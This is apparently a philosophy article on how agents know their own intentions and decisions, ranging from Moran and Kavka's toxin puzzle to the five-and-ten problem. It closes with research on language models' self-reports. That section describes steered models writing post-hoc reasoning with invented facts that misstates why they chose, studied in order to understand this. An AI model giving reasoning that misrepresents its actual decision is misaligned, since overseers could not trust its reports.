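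Paul (2015) objects in *The transparency of intention* that people's reasons often don't determine what they intend. A runner on an unfamiliar trail may take the right-hand fork for no particular reason and still know which way she means to turn. A drinker can know that he intends to go on a bender tonight even though he thinks he has much better reasons not to. Likewise, the walker with the bad knee knows that she is going right, up the hill, although she has concluded she ought to go left.

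Moran might say that the second question in the list is "Which way shall I go?" and not "Which way *ought* I to go?" The walker can answer "right" to the "shall" question and "left" to the "ought" question. In *Replies to Critics* (2007), Moran denies that his picture of deliberation is objectionably intellectualist. But if weak-willed people and people with no preference can answer the "shall" question, reasons alone do not supply the answer. These people have to decide, and Moran would still have to explain how deciding gives them knowledge.

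### Byrne, Setiya and Paul

Alex Byrne thinks the last step is an inference. In his half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), he proposes that people reason from "I will go left" to "I intend to go left". He doubts that they reason in the other direction. Someone who often fails to do what she intends would be rash to conclude from her intention alone that she will go to a dinner party. Yet once she decides to go, she believes she will.

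However, people foresee many things they do not intend. A student who has skipped the lectures believes she will fail the exam, and a man planning to run a marathon believes he will wear down his shoes. Byrne answers that people do not infer an intention from a belief about the future when they think the belief rests on good evidence. The student's belief rests on how little she has studied, but the walker's belief that she will go left does not rest on evidence. This also explains why the walker cannot use the method to find out what her companion intends, since her beliefs about what he will do rest only on evidence.

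An MIT seminar handout, *Intention*, sets out several of Paul's objections to this account. One is that the marathon runner's evidence that he will wear down his shoes includes his intention to run. So he apparently has to know what he intends before he can know not to infer an intention to wear them down. Byrne could reply that the runner's evidence is that he *will* run, which he can believe before asking himself what he intends.

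Another of Paul's objections is harder to answer. An anxious person may be convinced, without evidence, that she is about to trip and fall. She should then conclude, by Byrne's rule, that she intends to trip. People also say "I intend to get petrol on the way home, although I might forget" precisely when they are unwilling to say that they *will* get petrol, so they have no premise from which to infer the intention.

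Setiya's account is similar to Byrne's but involves no inference. He holds that an intention is itself a belief about what one is doing or will do, and that this belief can guide and motivate the action. If the walker has such a belief about going left, she already intends to go left. Setiya can say that the anxious person's belief that she will trip is not an intention, because she has not made up her mind to trip. The handout objects that it is unclear how she could tell this by the transparent method. Whether she has made up her mind is a fact about her, and looking at the path will not reveal it.

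Paul starts from the decision instead. Paul thinks that when the walker says to herself "I'll go left", these words can *be* her decision, and she need not have decided earlier. The walker then infers from her decision that she intends to go left. So Paul agrees with Carruthers that people interpret themselves, but rejects his view that decisions are never conscious.

Moran would probably say that this leaves the walker too much like a spectator of her own mind. In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler (2018) defends the view that self-knowledge rests on empirical justification against the complaint that it makes people "mere observers of a passing cognitive show". Paul has a good answer too, because the walker produces the evidence by deciding, which her companion cannot do for her.

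Byrne, Setiya and Moran mainly explain how people know their intentions, which can last for years. Paul says the walker infers her intention from her decision, so Paul also has to explain how the walker knows of that decision. Paul says that a decision is a self-conscious thought, and that taking a thought such as "It is settled, I shall go left" to be a decision is the same thing as deciding.

### A resolution that was never made

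At a New Year's party, a man sincerely tells his family that he has decided to stop smoking, but the next morning he lights a cigarette as usual. He may have decided to stop and then changed his mind. Paul thinks we should usually explain decisions that people don't carry out this way, because people can change their minds about what to do without learning anything new.

Paul allows that a decision sometimes fails to produce an intention. Her example is Anna, who decides to end a love affair that is ruining her reputation and harming her children. Anna loves her lover so passionately and loathes her husband so much that she cannot bring herself even to try. Paul says that Anna decided to end the affair but never really intended to. If Anna infers from her decision that she intends to end it, she is wrong about what she intends, even though she is right that she decided to end it.

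The smoker might also be wrong about his decision. Perhaps he wanted so badly to please his family that he took himself to have decided, although he never stopped wondering whether to quit. Paul concedes that we might then have reason to deny that he decided. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that taking a thought to be a decision makes it one.

The claim is more plausible if "taking" means committing oneself and not merely believing something about the thought. Believing that one has promised, for example, does not create a promise. But on this reading, the smoker can believe that he has committed himself when he has not. So even if Descartes was right that nobody can decide without knowing it, people can still be wrong when they think they have decided.

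### A decision made earlier

Suppose the walker decides at breakfast to take the left-hand path, and on the bus her companion asks which way she intends to go. If she thinks the question through again, she may choose the hill instead. She would then know what she intends now, but not what she decided at breakfast.

Byrne similarly objects to Moran that people often know their own minds about things they decided long ago and have no need to deliberate about. On Byrne's account, the walker can recall that she is going left and infer that she intends to, while on Paul's she can remember deciding. Paul adds that the decision can still justify her belief about her intention after she has forgotten making it, much as people can know a historical date without remembering the lesson in which they learnt it.

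Remembering the decision can still be useful. In another of Paul's examples, a man finds that he intends to build a squirrel house. He sees good reasons both to build it and not to bother, and he can't remember why he chose to. If he at least remembers deciding, he may reasonably carry on, but if he doesn't, the intention may seem alien to him, and he would do well to decide again.

However, he cannot learn what he decided before by deciding again. He knows the earlier decision through ordinary memory, which can fail, as it seems to have done for many participants in the choice blindness experiments.

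### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes an offer from an eccentric billionaire. He shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. The money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she may change her mind once she has it.

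The offer looks easy to accept, but her plans fail one after another:

- She plans to take the money and leave the toxin alone. But if that is still her plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink.
- She considers really drinking it, since a day of illness is a small price for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will make no difference. She will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.
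- She plans to form the intention tonight and abandon it tomorrow. But she can't intend to drink while planning to change her mind. At most, she intends to intend to drink.

The contract forbids her to arrange a separate incentive, such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she does not drink. It also forbids her to have a hypnotist implant the intention or to make herself forget the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters "I will drink that toxin" over and over.

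Kavka concludes that intentions are not inner performances or commands that people give themselves, because if they were, the woman could easily earn the money by forming the intention to drink the toxin. Intentions depend on reasons for *acting*, and she has only reasons for *intending*. This does not make intentions as rational as Moran's account may suggest. The runner had a reason to take one fork or the other, and the drinker saw something attractive in the bender, but the woman sees nothing to gain by drinking the toxin once the money is paid.

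The transparency method gives the right result here. If a friend asks her just before midnight whether she intends to drink, she can ask herself, "Shall I drink it tomorrow afternoon?" Her honest answer is no, so she knows before the scan that she does not intend to. If she asked herself whether it would be good to *intend* to drink, she would answer yes, but she would not learn from that answer what she intends.

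Paul's account needs more care. The woman's muttered words have the form of a decision, and she has a strong motive to take them for one. Paul has a good reply, which is that deciding to drink would commit her to planning around it, for example by cancelling dinner tomorrow evening, and she is making no such commitment.

Kavka mentions that some people could earn the money because they take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person could promise herself tonight that she would drink, which would give her a reason to drink tomorrow. If she asked herself whether she would drink, she could honestly answer yes. Because she could decide to drink, she would know her intention by deciding, as the walker does.

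### What an agent knows in deciding

Practical knowledge best covers the content of a decision. When the walker settles the question of which way to go, her answer is what she decides, so she does not have to find out afterwards what she decided. But she knows what she decided only as she thinks of it. If she decides to take the left-hand path and a farmer closed it this morning, she has decided to take a closed path without knowing it.

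Knowing that she has *decided* is less straightforward. "I'll go left" is about the path and her future, and does not mention a decision. A man who unlocks his office door out of habit can say "I'll unlock it" without having decided to. Wodeham's account had a similar gap. To know that she has decided, she must also recognise that the question was open and that she has now closed it. This is usually easy if she has just been asking herself the question, but it is a further thought about her own mind.

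Making a decision gives an agent very little knowledge of when she made it. She may know that she is settling the question now, but she is settling which way to go, not when to decide. She can't know just by deciding where the hand of a clock was at that moment, so Libet's participants could have practical knowledge of their decisions and still misdate them.

Making a decision gives an agent some knowledge of her reasons for it. If she decides to go left *for the shade*, she can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" without observing herself, because the shade is part of her plan. But she did not decide what would make the shade appeal to her, and she cannot tell just by deciding whether the smell of woodsmoke also drew her towards the wood. By deciding, she can know which reason she means to act on, but she needs other evidence to find out whether that reason is what moved her.

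## Whether an agent can know its decision before making it

By deciding to go left, the walker can know what she has decided. She might also have known it a minute earlier, while she was still comparing the paths. Philosophers who object to this idea have made at least three different claims:

- Nobody can know her own decision before she makes it.
- A person can know it beforehand, but not while she is deliberating.
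- She can know it even while she is deliberating, but the knowledge may lead her to choose badly.

Suppose an agent correctly predicts at breakfast that she will choose the wood, and doesn't think about the prediction again until she has chosen. If her prediction was knowledge, then an agent can know her decision before making it, but such knowledge may still be incompatible with deliberating.

### Ginet's argument that decisions have no causes

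In 1962 Carl Ginet used the claim that foreknowledge is impossible to argue that decisions have no causes. Oldenquist (1967), in *Self-Prediction*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If decisions can have causes, a person can know what she will decide before she decides it.
2. Nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it.
3. Therefore, decisions cannot have causes.

The first premise relies on the common view that if earlier conditions are enough to produce an event, someone who knew those conditions and the laws of nature could predict it. The second premise relies on the idea that deciding is making up one's mind. If the walker knows that she will go left, she has nothing left to decide, since either she has already made up her mind or she thinks the matter is not up to her, for instance because her companion is going to drag her.

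The standard reply is that the first premise is false. An event can be predictable even if not everyone can predict it in every situation. A scientist who kept quiet might predict the walker's decision from its causes even if the walker could not. Similarly, when the walker is in dreamless sleep, her sleep has causes and other people can know she is in it, but she can't know this at the time.

The second premise is doubtful too. Oldenquist lists several mistakes people may make when they claim to foresee their decisions. They may have already decided and only be waiting to announce it, or they may confuse a good guess with knowledge. But this does not show that everyone who claims to foresee a decision has made such a mistake. It is also not obvious that someone who knows what she will do has nothing left to decide.

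### Being certain and still having to decide

Hampshire and Hart distinguished certainty about one's conduct that rests on evidence from certainty that comes from deciding. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) treats a prediction as an answer to whether one *will* do something and a decision as an answer to whether *to* do it, and argues that a person can be certain whether they will do something before settling whether to do it.

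In one of Hieronymi's examples, a woman's best friend is sure that the woman will decide to adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgement and believes the prediction, but she does not yet see the reasons for adopting in the way her friend expects she will. She still has to make the decision. As she slowly comes to find the reasons convincing, she does not need to put the prediction out of her mind, and she may well think that her friend understands her.

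It matters that the woman relies on her friend's word. If she had predicted her decision by weighing the reasons for adopting, she might have decided in the process, and her certainty would then be practical knowledge. Instead, her belief about her decision does not come from making it. If people can gain knowledge from reliable friends, she seems to know her decision before she makes it, while she is still deliberating.

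Hieronymi argues that deliberation requires only an outcome that depends on the decision, and not, as an opponent might claim, an open future. If a patient has a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal whatever she does, the outcome is uncertain, but it would be pointless for her to deliberate about whether to let the condition develop. The adoption, by contrast, is certain but will happen only if the woman decides on it, so she can still deliberate about it.

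Foreknowledge can nevertheless lead people to reason badly. Hieronymi discusses Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Stephen White, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now to impress some popular people. His prediction may be correct, but he uses it to excuse acting on the sort of reason he should have resisted. His reasoning might have been acceptable if he had told the secret early because he expected that telling it later would do more damage.

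### Bets on one's own choice

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended a stronger thesis, that a deliberating agent should not even assign probabilities to the options she might choose. Levi said that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. On their view, while the walker is still choosing, she should not think it 70 per cent likely that she will go left.

Their arguments assume that we can measure a person's probabilities by the bets she would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains, and $90 is both the most she would pay for it and the least she would sell it for. Her *betting rate* for rain is then 90/200, or 0.45, which is supposed to be her probability for rain.

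Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument with an example that we can adapt to the walker. Suppose that the hill is worth $4 more to her than the wood, and that someone offers her a ticket that pays out if she goes left:

- If the ticket costs $10 and pays $15, she can gain $5 by going left. This is more than the $4 she loses by missing the hill, so she should buy the ticket and go left.
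- If the ticket costs $4 and pays $6, she can gain only $2, so she should refuse it and climb the hill.

Both tickets cost two-thirds of their payout. If she had a betting rate for going left, she would treat them alike, since each is a good buy only if her probability is above two-thirds. But she accepts one and refuses the other, because she cares about the size of the gain, not the ratio. Spohn concluded that she has no probability for going left.

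Levi's argument starts from a walker who already prefers the left-hand path. If a ticket pays $15 when she goes left, she can buy it and then go left, so she loses nothing by paying any price up to $15. Her betting rate for going left is therefore 15/15, or 1, which means she is certain that she will go left. But Levi also held that an option is not available to someone who is certain she will not take it. The right-hand path would then not be an option for her, and a rule to choose the better path would exclude nothing. Levi thought that such rules must sometimes exclude an option, so he rejected the assumption that she has probabilities for her options.

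In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi calls such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" because he thinks they play no role in deliberation. He says he is not accusing people who have them of contradicting themselves.

Rabinowicz replies that the arguments show only that betting is a bad way to measure these probabilities, not that they don't exist. A bet on her own choice gives the walker a new reason to make that choice, so it changes the probabilities it was supposed to measure.

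Rabinowicz also objects that Levi treats willingness to do two things together as willingness to do one of them. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Likewise, the walker may be willing to both buy the $15 ticket and go left, but unwilling to buy it if she might still go right. Levi answers that buying the ticket and going left is one of her options, so she can be sure of doing both if she chooses to. That is fair, but her willingness to pay then shows what she would choose once she had the offer, not what she expected to choose without it.

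Rabinowicz points out that the probabilities can be useful for deciding where to direct one's attention. If the walker thinks she is very unlikely to turn round and go home, she need not spend long considering it. The probabilities can also affect the choice itself. In a well-known puzzle, a man wants to avoid Death, who is waiting in one of two places and is good at predicting where people will go. When the man is inclined towards one place, he has evidence that Death is there, which gives him a reason to prefer the other.

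Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, describes a diner who thinks at lunchtime that he is 50 per cent likely to choose red wine that evening. If Levi and Spohn are right, this probability should disappear when he starts to think about the wine list and a new one should appear when he stops, even though he may have learned nothing about himself at either moment. The diner can also judge that he is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and less likely still to drink a shot of petrol. It is hard to believe that he must give up these judgements to choose.

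Hájek adds that the gaps in an agent's probabilities would spread beyond his own choices. Suppose someone is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, he could not have a probability for her worrying, because that would give him a probability for going to Iraq. Hájek admits that defenders of the thesis can accept such consequences.

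James Joyce, a philosopher of decision theory, allows agents to have probabilities for their own options. According to Fernandes in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Joyce and Ismael identify a decision with a belief about what one decides, which the agent can justifiably form without being constrained by the evidence. On this view, even if the walker has gone left nine times out of ten, she need not believe that she will choose the left today. She may become confident that she is choosing the hill, because her confidence helps make it true that she is.

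Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that the disagreement is largely about terminology or about how to model an agent. This seems right about much of it. Levi and Spohn have shown that something goes wrong when a person bets on her own choice, if probabilities have to guide her bets in the usual way. But if a probability only has to measure how strongly she expects something, the walker can expect to choose the left-hand path and still have to choose it.

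### A device that does the opposite

The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) separates the dispute about probabilities from the claim that some free choices cannot be predicted, even by someone who has full information about the agent, and even if the agent does nothing at random. A simple argument supports a version of this claim in which the agent learns of the prediction.

Oldenquist describes a machine that can do either of two things, *x* and *y*. To announce a prediction, someone has to put a punched card into the machine. If the card predicts *x*, the machine does *y*, and if the card predicts *y*, it does *x*. Any card the predictor inserts will therefore be wrong, no matter how much she knows about the machine or how long she calculates. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*, for a reason that is easier to see in Seth Lloyd's version.

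The machine is deterministic, and nobody would say that it has free will. The predictor can know exactly how it will respond to each card, but she can't insert a card that correctly predicts the response.

People can behave like the machine. Michael Scriven, in *Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines telling a man, with a smirk, that one knows what he will do about marrying a certain woman. The man may care more about proving the speaker wrong than about choosing well. But most people are not always so contrary. If someone tells the walker which path she will take, she might respond in any of four ways:

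| If she hears "left" | If she hears "right" | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| goes left | goes left | "left" |
| goes right | goes right | "right" |
| goes left | goes right | either |
| goes right | goes left | neither |

Only the walker who always does the opposite defeats every announced prediction. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a predictor can control someone like the walker who always does as she hears, because it can choose which true prediction to announce.

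A scientist can avoid the difficulty by keeping her prediction secret. Oldenquist suggests that she make it in a dungeon or on a distant planet, so that she couldn't reveal it even if she later wanted to. But a person who predicts her own decision can't keep the prediction from herself. If the walker is determined to do the opposite of whatever she predicts, she can't predict her choice correctly and still have the prediction in mind when she chooses.

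Oldenquist also argues that even people who are not contrary can never finish a complete causal proof of what they will decide. Suppose the walker tries to work out her decision from all its causes. Her prediction might itself affect the decision, so she has to check that it won't. What she learns by checking might affect the decision too, so she has to check again, and so on without end.

But people rarely need a complete causal proof to know something. The walker knows that the path will still be there this afternoon without having ruled out every possible landslide. She might also know that nothing she thinks about her own predictions will change her mind, and that would cover every step of the regress.

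### What it costs to foresee one's own decisions

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd uses a diagonal argument to study how much computation it takes to predict a decision. He treats deciders as Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, which receive a yes-or-no question and either answer it or run forever. Lloyd assumes that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, so he takes his results to cover people, and even a dog deciding whether to fight or flee.

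Alan Turing had proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It follows that no program can predict, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will reach an answer and what it will be. But real deciders have deadlines. Lloyd therefore gives his deciders a limit of *T* computational steps, which depends on the length of the problem, and counts silence as a no. A program can now predict every decision by running the decider until its time is up. Lloyd's main result is that no general method can always do this within the decider's own time limit. The proof goes roughly as follows:

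1. Number the deciders and the questions, and make a table in which row *d*, column *k* contains decider *d*'s answer to question *k*.
2. Suppose that some program can work out any entry in the table within the limit *T*.
3. Use it to build a new decider, *g*. Given question *k*, *g* works out how decider *k* answers question *k* and gives the opposite answer. These are the entries on the table's diagonal.
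4. Since *g* also finishes within the limit, it is one of the deciders in the table and has a number.
5. Now give *g* the question with that number. It has to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

So no such program exists, and any method that works for every decider must sometimes take more than *T* steps. The computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had shown that a number of steps proportional to *T* squared is enough to calculate *g*'s answers. So if a decider has a thousand steps, predicting its answer might take about a million.

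Lloyd extends the argument to deciders that answer questions about their own future decisions and concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." He thinks this explains why people feel that their decisions are open until they make them, even if everything they do has earlier causes.

The proof still allows a great deal of foresight, because it is about methods that work for *every* decider. A method that works for one person, or for most of her decisions, may be quick. Lloyd gives an example. He and his wife used to have lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that he might order anything, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order without simulating his brain.

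Lloyd could presumably have noticed the same pattern and predicted his own lunch. So his proof does not fully support his claim that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process. The proof does not rule out a decider learning her own habits, and researchers have trained language models to predict their own behaviour. The proof also counts steps rather than seconds, so a fast enough computer could simulate a slow decider and finish first.

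### The five-and-ten problem

Pierre's foreknowledge misled him because he wanted an excuse. A reasoner can also go wrong when it is only trying to make the best choice and every step of its logic is valid. Demski and Garrabrant describe a computer program that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and whose only goal is to maximize its money. It has a complete description of itself and its surroundings, in which it receives the value of whichever bill it takes.

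The program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "If I take the five, I get *x* dollars, and if I take the ten, I get *y* dollars." It takes the five if it finds a proof of such a sentence in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the program takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

Two facts about logic explain why. First, in the logic the program uses, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, so it counts as true whenever *p* is false. For example, if the walker goes left, "If she goes right, she will meet a dragon" counts as true.

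The other is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that a formal system can prove the following about some sentence: *if* the system contains a proof of the sentence, *then* the sentence is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the sentence itself. With □*S* for "*S* is provable", we can write this as

□(□*S* → *S*) → □*S*.

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. This is surprising because it seems harmless for a system to assert that whatever it proves is true.

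Now let *S* be the sentence "If the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0." The system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that *S* is provable.
2. Then the program will find a proof of *S*, because it searches for long enough.
3. *S* gives a higher payoff for the five, so the program will take the five.
4. It will then get $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
5. It will not take the ten, so "if it takes the ten, it gets $0" has a false if-clause and also counts as true.
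6. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, *S* is provable.

The program therefore finds a proof of *S* and takes the five.

All of these steps are valid and *S* is true, but the program uses *S* wrongly. It needs to work out what it *would* get if it took the ten, which is $10. The second half of *S* doesn't show this, since it is true only because the program does not take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. Searching for longer will not correct the mistake, because a longer search also finds the proof, and the program never takes the ten and observes the result.

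This program is somewhat contrived, since it takes the five whenever it finds a suitable proof and considers the ten only by default. A more natural program would find a payoff for each bill and take the bill with the higher payoff. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains that the argument works against such a program only if the program knows enough about the order in which it will find proofs. (UDT is updateless decision theory, developed for situations that depend on what an agent's algorithm chooses.) Demski and Garrabrant note that a program that looks for short proofs first will take the ten in this simple case. But if its surroundings are harder to predict, the shortest proof may be spurious.

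The problem remains if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. It might estimate the value of taking the ten from the probability of getting $10 *given* that it takes the ten. The usual formula divides the probability that both happen by the probability that it takes the ten. If the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

The agent could keep a little doubt about what it will do, but this doubt may mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. It therefore expects the right-hand path to be terrible and keeps going left, even if nothing is wrong with that path.

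### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that prevents spurious proofs, and Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses it as the first step of a program. Before comparing payoffs, the program checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. People who work on the problem call this "playing chicken with the universe".

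Suppose the system could prove that the program will not take the ten. The program would then take the ten, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it contains no such proof, and the program never has to act on one.

This also removes the misleading conditional. The program can prove from the description of its surroundings that if it takes the ten, it gets $10. If it could also prove that it gets $0 if it takes the ten, it could combine the two to prove that it does not take the ten. We have just seen that it cannot prove that it does not take the ten, so it cannot prove the misleading conditional either. It is left with the correct payoffs, so it takes the ten.

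The rule makes the program something like Oldenquist's machine, which does the opposite of what a card predicts. The program can no longer prove in advance which bill it will leave, but this lets it compare the bills properly. Benson-Tilsen shows that one class of simple agents can guarantee the best result only by using some strategy of this kind.

Benson-Tilsen is not entirely happy with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the rule. Slepnev's version needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given sentence is provable.

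### Which agents these results concern

The argument about contrary agents applies to people as well as machines, but only when they learn of the prediction and are inclined to defy it. Lloyd's result covers any decider that a computer could simulate, but it rules out only a prediction method that is both general and always quick.

The five-and-ten problem is much narrower, because it arises only for an agent that can prove things about its own program and that treats a logical conditional as a guide to what would happen if it acted differently. People do not choose between banknotes this way. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who knows she will take the ten may find it absurd to imagine taking the five, and may think "I'd have to be blind!", but still sees that she would end up with less money. They think the problem is worth studying because nobody has fully explained how people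 manage this, rather than because they expect intelligent machines to have trouble with such a choice.

None of these results applies to a decision that the agent has already made. Oldenquist's machine could print a correct record of what it has just done, because the record would come too late to affect the action. Once Lloyd's decider has reached its answer, it could store the answer and look it up, so nobody would have to simulate the decider to learn it. The program that took the five can safely prove that it did, because it is no longer using the proof to choose a bill.

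If a walker's companion tells her that she has decided to go left, she can go right to spite him. She has then made a second decision, and what he said about the first is still true, so this case is not an exception.

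## Whether language models can report their own decisions

Psychologists can seldom check a person's report of a decision against the decision itself, because they cannot read the decision from the person's brain. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are easier to inspect. Researchers can record every number a model computes, change some of them, and run the model again on the same text. This lets them test whether the model's report about a choice depends on whatever produced the choice.

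A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, in a series of steps called *layers*. It then gives every possible next token a probability. The program running the model picks a token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

### What could count as a decision

Suppose someone asks a model to choose between the wood and the hill, and it writes "wood". If the two words were equally probable and a random number picked between them, nothing in the model settled the choice beforehand, so only the written word could count as the decision. But if the model's activations had already made "wood" almost certain, that internal state is a better candidate, because it settles what the model will write much as the walker's decision settles where she will go. Calling the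 state a decision in this sense does not imply that the model has a will.

Claude, a model made by Anthropic, seems to have such states when it writes verse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers examined Claude's activations at the end of the first line of a couplet and found signs that it was going to end the next line with "rabbit". When they altered the activations to favour "mouse", the line ended with "mouse" about half the time. Altering the activations tested whether the state helped produce the choice or only predicted it, as the readiness potential may do in people.

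Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of them seem to choose before they reason. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two small models two sets of requests, along with software tools that might or might not help. For each request, the model had to either use a tool or reply without one. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple statistical formula that predicts the choice from the model's activations, and applied it just before the first word of reasoning. They measured how often the probe rated tool use as more likely in a case where the model went on to use a tool than in a case where it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests.

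They then pushed the activations towards or away from using a tool. The strongest push changed between 11 and 79 per cent of the choices, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. A push in an unrelated direction changed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. The unaltered model replied that it could not play music, while the altered one reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged the reasoning in cases where a push had made one of the models use a tool on the first set of requests. The judges agreed about 58 cases, and in 53 of these they found that the reasoning relied on invented facts or wishes.

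Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, obtained similar results with yes-or-no questions. One altered model supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. But on logic puzzles, where written reasoning improved most models' accuracy, the probe scored only 0.69 to 0.88, so models probably work out some answers as they write. The probe was almost perfect on questions about anachronisms, but every model changed its answer more than half the time when Cox and colleagues replaced its reasoning with a mistaken argument for the other answer. In these cases the early state seems closer to a strong inclination than to a decision.

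The invented reasons resemble the one given by the split-brain patient who said he was going to get a Coke. However, both teams kept pushing the activations while the models wrote, so the push may have directly produced the false statements. The experiments show that a model's written reasoning can misstate why it made a choice, but not that the model would be wrong if asked what it had chosen.

### What a report has to do

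A correct report is not enough for access, since a model may have learned from its training data what to write about itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The dependence does not run through text the model has already written.
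- The model registers the state as a state of its own before reporting it.

Lindsey explains the last condition with a hypothetical example in which researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and then writes "love" because the stimulation has made that word likely. The report is accurate and depends on the model's state, but the model need not have recognised anything about itself.

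The condition about earlier text excludes a case that first looked like self-knowledge. After writing a sentence, some models can correctly report their *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly they pick tokens. They infer it from their behaviour, which gives them no privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature, whatever the setting, and one asked for a factual sentence reports a low one. A second model that sees the same request and sentence guesses the temperature just as well.

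### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the first one's responses. Both learned from the same record of the first model's behaviour, but the first model predicted itself better than the second did, so something besides the record must have helped it.

Siyuan Song and colleagues suspect that a model's advantage in predicting itself comes only from similarity. In their tests of models' knowledge of language, a model predicted another model better the more alike the two were. Every model is most like itself, and they found no advantage beyond what that similarity would predict. If they are right, a model's success at predicting itself does not show that it has special access to its own workings.

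Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel suggest in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the model may be simulating itself. Given a hypothetical prompt, it may run the computation it would run if the prompt were real, and then describe the result. No other model can run quite the same computation, so this would be privileged access. It would also resemble the walker's transparent method, by which she can learn what she intends now but not what she decided earlier. Binder's model predicted choices it had not yet made, so its success does not show that it could report a choice it had already made.

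### Reporting what influenced a choice

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report what their choices are based on. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of fictitious characters. Each character cared about several features of a product to different degrees, which the researchers set at random. The training examples showed the characters' choices but not how much they cared about each feature. The researchers then asked the models how much each feature had counted in their choices.

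Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, describe a later version. One character, Gregor Samsa, is choosing a washing machine and may care a lot about noise and little about price. The model sees two machines and answers "A" or "B". In a separate conversation, it gives a weight between −100 and 100 to each of five features. Samsa's weights are random, so the model cannot infer them from common beliefs about washing machines, and it cannot look back at its choices because the conversation is new.

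Singh and colleagues doubt many claims of this kind, but they accept that the models in the original experiment reported their weights accurately and that the experiment had strong controls against the models inferring those weights from the question. Lindsey notes that training can improve such reports further.

Atkinson and colleagues found that a model can learn to choose well long before it can report how it chooses. They trained a large open model, Qwen3-32B, on the choices of a hundred characters. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights revealed by its choices. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about equally well but never learned to report accurately. Two of them gave reports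 that correlated negatively with their choices, which nobody has explained.

As the large model learned to report the characters' preferences, it began storing them five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that produce such descriptions to use it. To test this, they trained a smaller model that had failed to report preferences, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. It then reported them much more accurately.

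They also compared 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. They measured how far the same learned components contributed to choosing and to reporting, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The two groups overlapped, so one cannot tell from this measure whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. Some models may give accurate reports through a process that has little to do with how they choose.

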